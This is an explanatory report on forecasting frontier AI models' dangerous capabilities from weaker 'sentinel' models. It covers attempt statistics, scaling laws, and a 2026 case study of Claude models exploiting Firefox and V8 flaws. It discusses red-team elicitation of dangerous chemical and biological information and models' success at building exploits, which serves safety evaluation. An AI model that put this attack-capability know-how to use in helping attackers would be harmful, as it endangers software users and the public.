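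For long tasks, testers can count completed steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours to complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A pass-or-fail score would have rated Opus 4.6 the same as a model that could not complete the first step, even though it completed half the steps on average.

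Counting stages can hide skills that a model needs only later in the task. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part that involves ordinary computer systems, so its result gave little information about its skill with the industrial part. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester could reduce this problem by starting some attempts with the earlier steps already done. The number of completed steps also doesn't measure the remaining difficulty, since the last few may be the hardest.

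Another possible response is how much of a worked solution a model needs to succeed half the time, which a tester could measure by revealing the solution in increasing amounts. If that share falls from 80% to 50% to 20% over three generations, the models are approaching unaided success, even though all three would score near zero without help. This measure extends the use of hints by van Adrichem and colleagues. The main risk is that a hint may supply the one insight that makes the task difficult, so a model that needs only 10% of the solution may still be far from solving the task alone. Testers can check for this by hiding different parts of the solution in turn.

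When there is no automatic check, a person or a model has to grade partial success, and the choice of grader affects the result. Jin and colleagues used a language model to judge how useful harmful answers would be. It ranked answers in roughly the same order as three human experts (rank correlation 0.63), but its scores averaged 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. They therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A developer who set an alert threshold using experts' scores and then used this judge for grading would get false alarms.

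Every response also has a ceiling. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest self-contained cyber tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, even with a tight limit on tokens. Those tasks can no longer show whether the next model is better. To follow a capability over several generations of models, a tester needs tasks that the current sentinel fails and a measure of how badly it fails them.

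### How many attempts are enough?

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a sentinel's true success rate is 0.5%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so a tester who stopped there would more likely than not report that the model could not do the task. With 600 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* to study how the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts.

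If all *n* attempts fail, the same calculation gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate, which is the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% probability. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Failures with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
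|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

The last column matters because an attacker may be able to try many times. Even after 600 failures, a tester cannot rule out a success rate high enough that an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To be reasonably sure that the attacker's chance is no more than 10%, the tester needs nearly 30 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. Running that many is practical only for cheap tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one full attempt at an AISI simulation with a frontier model costs $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, 300 attempts would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million, and 300 failures would still leave an upper limit of 1% on the success rate.

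A few successes also leave the true success rate uncertain. If a model succeeds twice in several hundred attempts, as one Claude model did in a 2026 test, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times it. Ten attempts are too few to compare two models that both succeed sometimes. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one in 3 of 10. The 95% intervals are roughly 26% to 88% and 7% to 65%, so these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never done, and this strengthens the evidence.

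These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts, for instance by using error messages to repair its program. An attacker who works that way may do better than the formula predicts. The assumption also fails if every attempt has the same handicap, such as a broken tool, in which case 600 failures should count more like one than like 600 independent failures.

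Testers should also avoid pooling attempts at different tasks. If a model fails 100 tasks six times each, the 600 failures put an upper limit of about 0.5% on its average success rate. For any single task the upper limit is 39%, because the model has tried it only six times. Averages can also hide differences between tasks when a model sometimes succeeds. Suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time on each of ten tasks, and another always succeeds on one task and never on the other nine. Both average 10%, but after 20 attempts per task, the first will probably have solved about nine of the tasks at least once, and the second will have solved only one.

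Kazdan and colleagues estimate how success rates vary across tasks and use that distribution to predict what more attempts would achieve. They concentrate attempts on the hardest tasks, because once a model has solved a task several times, further successes add little information about what it might do in thousands of attempts. Using an average of between one and 100 attempts per task, they generally predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per task more accurately than earlier methods did. This suggests stopping a sentinel's attempts on easy tasks early and using the remaining attempts on tasks it has not yet solved.

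More attempts cannot replace longer ones. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulations, but only 2.5 million in the set of shorter tasks it uses to track progress. AISI says the lower limit understates what models can do. Forty short attempts use about as many tokens as one long one, but may all end before the model reaches the difficult part. AISI has also found that models solve some of the harder tasks, about 8% of its set, only late in long runs. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore make a few long attempts before deciding how short the rest can be.

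### Forecasting rare behaviour in the same model

Testers can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare success without waiting for one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on a small number of queries to forecast what a model might do over a very large number. For each test query, they estimated an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the behaviour being tested for. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually seem harmless if a tester tries it once, but its probability is still useful for the forecast.

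The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities matter most, and the researchers found that these highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If *Q* is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, then −log(−log *Q*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fitted this line to the ten highest values in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

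Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, which one query in 100 reaches, and the highest is 1%, which one in 1,000 reaches. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in *n* reduces the size of the logarithm by a third. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to about 3.1, a probability of 4.6%. By the same rule, the most effective of 100,000 queries should work about 13% of the time. The real method uses all ten of the highest probabilities, but the reasoning is the same.

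Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast how effective the best of as many as 90,000 would be, and in some settings the forecast covered nearly three orders of magnitude more queries than the test. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model seem safer than it is.

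The researchers also forecast the total risk, the chance that at least one query succeeds when each gets a single answer. This can be high even if each query is unlikely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.001% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time. Because the forecasts depend on only ten values, they can change noticeably with the choice of test queries. The forecasts also rely on later queries resembling the tested ones, so an attacker who adapts to the model's answers could succeed more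 often than forecast.

These forecasts are about more use of the same model, not about a stronger model. In the formula, *n* is the number of queries, and no term represents the model's size or training. A more capable successor could have a different elicitation probability for every query, and a different line through the highest ones. Its probabilities might even be lower if its developer had trained it to refuse more reliably, since the misuse tests depended on a model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. A tester could still use the method to estimate, from 1,000 queries, whether a sentinel without refusals would show a dangerous ability somewhere in 100,000. That would reveal a weaker response than direct testing could practically find, but only in the sentinel itself.

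## Forecasting the frontier model from the sentinel's result

After measuring how often a sentinel succeeds, a tester still needs a way to convert that rate into a forecast for the target. Toxicologists have the same problem, because a dose that harms rats may be harmless or deadly to people. Similarly, if a small model succeeds 3% of the time, its larger successor could succeed 5% or 90% of the time.

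### Safety factors

Toxicologists set a limit for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by a safety factor. If rats tolerate 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight and the factor is ten, the limit for people is 10 milligrams per kilogram. According to the National Academies, such estimates are often based on very little data. They recommend research to predict how sensitive people are compared with each species, which would leave less uncertainty for the factor to cover.

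Species can differ both in the dose they receive and in how they respond to it. Jutin, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Susceptibility to PM2.5-Induced Pulmonary Pathology* that the same concentration of dust in the air delivers different doses to different species because their airways and breathing differ. They also cite a two-year experiment in which rats and monkeys breathed diesel exhaust, coal dust or both. The monkeys' lungs retained at least as much material as the rats', but only the rats developed significant inflammation and scarring, so using the rats to predict illness in the monkeys would have raised a false alarm.

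Converting results between models also takes two steps. The first relates the computing power and data used to train a model to its general ability, and the second relates that ability to its success rate at a dangerous task. Developers may get different levels of ability from the same computing power, and equally able models may differ at the dangerous task.

Testers can't just multiply a sentinel's success rate by ten, as toxicologists do with their safety factor, because 0.5% would become 5%, which may be far too low for a much stronger target, and 20% would become an impossible 200%. They could instead apply a factor to computing power, as Anthropic did with its abandoned sixfold buffer, or add a margin in points on a scale of ability. Either way, because they expect the target to be more capable than the sentinel, they need a best estimate of the difference and then a margin for the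 error in that estimate.

### Scaling laws within one family

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to several models, for how performance changes with size, data or computing power. A developer can train a series of small models with the target's recipe, fit the formula and extend it to the target's budget. OpenAI did this for HumanEval, the test of short programs, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It successfully predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The formula was

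−average of log(pass rate) = *a* × *C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is computing power and *a* and *k* are constants fitted to the small models.

In an invented example, two small models are trained with a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the target's computing power, and their typical pass rates are 5% and 9%. The left side of the formula is 3.0 for the first and 2.4 for the second, so a tenfold increase in computing power reduces it by a fifth. Three more tenfold increases reduce it to 1.23, which gives a forecast pass rate of about 29% for the target. If the second model's pass rate had been 10%, the forecast would have been 35%.

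The formula can't be applied to a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so it can't forecast a dangerous ability from sentinels that always fail. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem may occasionally worsen with scale, so a good forecast of an average may be wrong about the one task that matters. An accurate forecast of HumanEval scores would not have helped much with programming agents, since Yu and colleagues found that HumanEval tended to rank base models backwards.

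### Scales that cover many families

Every model family and every test needs its own constants, and most families have only three to five models to fit them to. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) got around this by combining public results from 77 models in 21 families. One number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores on eight standard tests, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. The first is roughly a measure of general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

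With a single ability score *S*, their method uses two formulas:

*S* = *θ* × log *C* + *ν*

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × *S* + *α*

The first formula converts computing power into ability, and *θ* and *ν* differ from family to family. The second converts ability into the success rate *p* on a harder task, with the same *β* and *α* for every family. Its left side is the *log-odds* of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. In the full version, *S* is a short list of scores, each with its own weight.

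Within each family, the main ability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power. To test the second formula, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict GPT-4's results on tests of agents. They report that the prediction was precise, and that programming ability contributed most to it. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they also predicted several abilities that other researchers had called emergent, and the gains that stronger models would get from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models was enough to reproduce many of these results.

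An outside tester can use the second formula without knowing how much computing power went into a model, but needs the model's scores on the standard tests. The GPT-4 prediction therefore used GPT-4's results on easy tests to predict its results on hard ones. A developer that wants a forecast before training the target must first predict the target's scores on the easy tests, which adds another source of error.

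The standard tests also wear out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. A model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*A* − *D*))),

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as enough other models connect the tests they did take.

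Ho and colleagues checked the scale by using it to predict models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted the relationship between ability and time horizon to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual tests that had enough data. But they chose the held-out models at random, so most were presumably within the ability range of the fitted models, and it is harder to predict the time horizon of a model stronger than any of those.

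This scale has two weaknesses that are especially important for dangerous capabilities. First, when nearly every model fails a new test, the fit tends to overestimate the test's difficulty, so a developer that put a very hard cyberattack exercise on the scale would probably forecast success later than it would happen. Second, the scale hides specialisation because it gives each model a single number. Claude models did better than expected on a test of software repair and worse on one involving images. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, on a rescaled version of this index but did not lead on software engineering. A tester who used the overall index to forecast skill at exploiting software could underestimate a model that specialised in code.

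*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) applied a similar two-step method to agents. It used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and then used the rating to predict its test scores. The tests included Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The paper made separate forecasts for low and high levels of elicitation. Similarly, a sentinel's result needs a different conversion if the sentinel was tested with basic tools than if its testers spent months improving its tools.

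### From 3% to 50%

A forecast can depend heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose two sentinels are ten points apart on an ability index and succeed at a task in 1% and 3% of attempts. The natural logarithms of their odds of success (1 to 99 and 3 to 97) are −4.60 and −3.48, so the log-odds rise by 1.12 over ten points, or 0.112 per point. At a 50% success rate, the log-odds are zero. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, a model will reach 50% when it is 3.48 / 0.112, or about 31, points above the stronger sentinel.

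Other assumptions fit the same two success rates and give very different answers.

| Assumption | Distance from 3% to 50% |
|---|---|
| The success rate rises by equal percentage points | 235 points |
| The task has ten equally hard steps, and the log-odds of completing each one rise steadily | 53 points |
| The log-odds of completing the whole task rise steadily | 31 points |
| The log-odds rise twice as fast from now on | 16 points |

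The first assumption is a poor one, since success rates seldom follow a straight line from near zero to 50%. The others are all plausible, and recent index scores help put them in terms of time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154. GPT-6 Astra, which came about nine and a half months later, has a score of 166. At that pace, a gain of 53 points would take three and a half years, 31 points two years and 16 points one year.

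The index scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4. With the same success rates, if the two sentinels in the example were really five points apart instead of ten, the slope would be twice as steep and the forecast would fall to 16 points.

The small number of attempts causes even more uncertainty. If the tester saw one success in 100 attempts with the weaker sentinel and three in 100 with the stronger one, the 95% intervals for the true success rates are 0.03% to 5.4% and 0.6% to 8.5%. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, the second would get at least three of the four about 31% of the time. The slope could be roughly −0.12 to 0.34 per point. At the steepest slope, a model only ten points above the stronger sentinel would reach a 50% success rate, but at a slope of zero or less, no model ever would.

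Estimating the slope to within a quarter of its value would take about 6,600 attempts on each sentinel. The forecast would then range from 25 to 41 points, still assuming that log-odds rise in a straight line. Testers can get more information per attempt from an easier version of the task. After 100 attempts, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1.0 at a success rate of 1% and 0.2 at 50%. Hints can bring weak models' success rates closer to 50%, but testers then have to estimate the success rate without hints from the rate with them.

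A developer that wants early warning should plan for the steep end of the range. In the example with 100 attempts, it should prepare for a model to succeed half the time after ten points of progress, or about eight months at the recent pace. If the steep slope is right, a developer that planned for the central estimate of 31 points would be unprepared for more than a year.

### How often forecasts fail

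Some tasks don't follow any of these curves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a simple, predictable relationship with pretraining loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

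The share may differ for other tasks, since the 46 were ordinary language tests from one study. The same task could also change category when the experiment changed. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and highlighted three with different trends. CommonsenseQA improved predictably in one group's experiments but changed direction in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. Another task showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models had losses that were too similar. A tester with three sentinels of nearly the same ability could easily miss a trend for the same reason.

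The text used to measure loss also affected which models seemed to improve faster. When researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text on a test of answering questions in conversation, the faster group depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

Long extrapolations have a further problem, which Lourie and colleagues studied in their 2026 experiments with small models. The usual law for loss is

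loss = *ε* + *ζ* / *N*^*ι* + *η* / *D*^*κ*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and the Greek letters are constants. The constant *ε* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Small models are far from that limit, so they reveal little about its value. The researchers fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of one with 268 million, about eight times larger than the largest in the fit. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart when extended much further. They recommend a few widely separated sizes over many similar ones.

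Even an accurate curve gives forecasts that are too low if progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues calculated that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They also found that the leading models' ability had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none.

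A developer can use such errors to set its margin. If it had made ten earlier forecasts and the target had crossed the threshold up to nine points sooner than predicted, a margin of nine points would have covered all ten. At the recent pace, the developer would need to have safeguards ready about seven months before the forecast date. A margin would not help with a task on which performance changes direction, because the sentinel's trend may point the wrong way. Before relying on a forecast, the developer should check that the trend predicts a model that was left out of the fit.

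### Why computing power is a poor common scale

Computing power is a convenient scale for forecasting because a developer knows a training run's budget before it begins, and it works reasonably well for models with the same recipe. It works less well between generations, because developers find better algorithms and data that let them reach the same ability with less computing power. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. An outsider who relied on those estimates would misjudge both the budget and the capability Anthropic got from it.

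Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls about sixfold a year. If a target were trained two years after its sentinel with the same computing power, it would perform as if it had been trained with 36 times as much. Their plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, so the two-year advantage could be anywhere from none to 2,500-fold. On their ability scale, better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year when computing power is fixed, while leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year in total.

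Policies that use effective compute are meant to correct for such gains, but a gain can depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17, and the researchers extrapolated a 91-fold advantage at the scale of the first transformer models in 2017. A developer that measured a new method's benefit only on a small sentinel could therefore greatly underestimate its benefit to the target.

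### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Loss avoids part of this problem because it falls whether the improvement comes from more computing power or from better pretraining methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss doesn't include what the model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these approximate figures for four OpenAI models.

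| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A tester who had used GPT-4o as a sentinel and forecast o3's score from the difference in loss would have expected almost no improvement.

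Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token can be lower even if its models are no better. The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data, as Lourie and colleagues warn, so it may not hold from one generation of a company's models to the next.

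The trend in loss can also change abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate reduced loss as much as five years at the old one, so a forecast made in January would soon have been years behind. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

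Even with a reliable forecast of loss, developers would still have to do the second step of the conversion, from general ability to a particular danger. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". OpenAI could use that range to decide when to test more widely, but not which tests to prepare.

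## A test case from 2026: software exploits by successive Claude models

In early 2026, two successive Anthropic models took nearly the same test of hacking skill. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always failed, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a month after publishing that result, usually succeeded. A security company then reported that much smaller models could do part of what Mythos Preview had done. We can now judge how well the previous generation and a group of small models from outside Anthropic would have worked as sentinels.

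The test concerned *exploits*, which are programs that use a flaw in software to make the software do what an attacker wants. A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits for them.

### The result from Opus 4.6

Over two weeks in February 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Anthropic then asked the model to exploit the flaws the company had reported to Mozilla. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits the damage from such flaws.

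The two successes showed that Opus 4.6 could sometimes build an exploit under these conditions, at about $2,000 per exploit, and that an attacker willing to make several hundred attempts would probably get one. They did not show how fast the success rate would rise, because estimating that requires results from more than one model.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote that, given the rate of progress, "it is unlikely that the gap" between finding and exploiting flaws "will last very long". This forecast was right, but it had no date and depended on progress in other tests. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) mention two of these in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*: Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on Cybench and in four months on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws. Starting from 0.8% and doubling every four months, the success rate on Firefox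 exploits would have taken over two years to reach the level Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April.

### The result from Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program 29 more times. According to the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, Anthropic sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and ran five trials from each, 250 in all. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card's charts, lists Mythos Preview's rates as 72.4% for full success and 84.0% for full or partial success. In 250 trials, those rates equal exactly 181 full successes and 210 full or partial successes.

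Unlike the March protocol, the April one had a fixed number of trials and gave half marks for partial control. Each trial started from one category of crash, but the model could survey all the crashes and choose the most promising, so judging which flaw to use became part of the task. The sandbox was still missing. These changes can't explain the difference between the models, because Opus 4.6 scored only 0.8% on the April version, which is again two successes.

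The count of 181 exaggerates the jump in one respect, because almost all the successful runs used the same two flaws, whichever crash they started from. The 250 trials were therefore far from independent. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

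The size of the jump also depends on what testers measure. The following table compares the two models on several tests, including ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used ExploitGym with a two-hour limit and some defences switched off.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
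| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |
| Less serious crashes found in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Firefox, at least partial control (250 trials) | 38 | 210 |
| ExploitGym, exploits of the intended flaw (898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox, full exploits (250 trials) | 2 | 181 |
| Full control in the same 7,000 runs on open-source software | 0 | 10 |

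Mythos Preview was ahead by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 on the first three measures, and by a factor of ten or more on complete exploits. All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of this jump. If an exploit takes ten equally hard steps, Opus 4.6's 0.8% success rate corresponds to a 62% chance of completing each step, and Mythos Preview's 72.4% to a 97% chance, which is still a large improvement per step.

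Opus 4.6 would have been a better sentinel if partial successes had been counted. Sonnet 4.6, its smaller sibling, gained partial control in 11 of the 250 trials and never built a full exploit. Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 38. If the next model had improved on Opus by as much as Opus had improved on Sonnet, measured in log-odds, it would have gained at least partial control in about 41% of trials. The actual figure was 84%, so the forecast would have been much too low, but still a far clearer warning than two successes.

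Even this forecast would have been weakly supported, because its slope would have depended on which version of the test was used. Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet could recognise those flaws as promising but not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

### How much notice it gave

Anthropic published Opus 4.6's result on 6 March and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the makers of other software had 32 days' notice, which was too short for many of them. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. When it announced Mythos Preview, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

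Anthropic itself had even less notice. It began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, ten days before it published the Opus result. Even if it had that result some days before publishing it, the lead time was very short, and its staff may have started using the new model before the result was known.

Checkpoints of the target model, Mythos Preview, gave Anthropic more useful warning than the previous generation of models did. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before putting it into wide internal use. Later tests of its hacking skills led Anthropic to restrict it to selected partners.

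Mythos Preview could also serve as a sentinel for other models. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at its level would become widely available within six to 12 months. If they were right, software makers had much more warning of those models than of Mythos Preview.

### Did the jump leave the trend?

The most independent evidence comes from AISI, which tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, known as their 80% time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

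At the February rate, tasks would have become about a third longer in two months. AISI can't measure precisely how far Mythos Preview exceeded that, because the model reached the ceiling of AISI's test. The older trend didn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the jump was much less visible in METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill, where the doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

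Anthropic's index of general ability also began rising faster with Mythos Preview, though how much faster depended considerably on the method and the tests included. The company attributed the acceleration to particular advances by its human researchers. If that is correct, no test of Opus 4.6 could have revealed the cause, because that model had not benefited from those advances.

Another series does show a continuing, though steep, trend. Cheng and colleagues measured how much simulated money Claude models could steal by exploiting smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5, and every 0.7 months from then on. The latest version of this test has only 12 contracts, so exploiting one or two valuable ones can change the total considerably.

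The improvement also did not extend to every later Claude model. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. They left V8's defences on and gave each model the patch that had fixed the flaw. The results below count a flaw towards a stage if the model reached that stage in at least one of three runs.

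| | Caused a crash or similar fault | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, never ran its own code. A tester who had taken the two Firefox exploits as a warning about the next Opus model would probably have considered them a false alarm. Anthropic reported a similar gap in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which had become better at finding flaws but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The March 2026 forecast therefore came true quickly for the Mythos models and much more slowly for the Opus models.

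The smaller models' results would also have misled testers about Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same results, so a tester who extrapolated from them would have expected a larger model to do only slightly better.

### Could small models have given the warning?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the security company AISLE isolated the faulty function, added some explanation of its role, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

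A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, separated the models more clearly. One of the eight recovered the whole problem, another came close, and a third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, wrongly classified the code as robust. Fort concludes that cybersecurity ability is "jagged", with no model best at everything, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its business is such a system, run with models from several developers.

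The main objection is that AISLE had already done the search for the small models. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty function in a large body of code, while AISLE gave the small models only that function, sometimes with a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) supports the objection. Semgrep, which also makes code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times on each file. None of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD file gave a fully correct answer. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming a different one. When Semgrep isolated the FreeBSD function, the three leading closed models recognised the flaw every time, so most of the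 difficulty lay in finding the relevant code.

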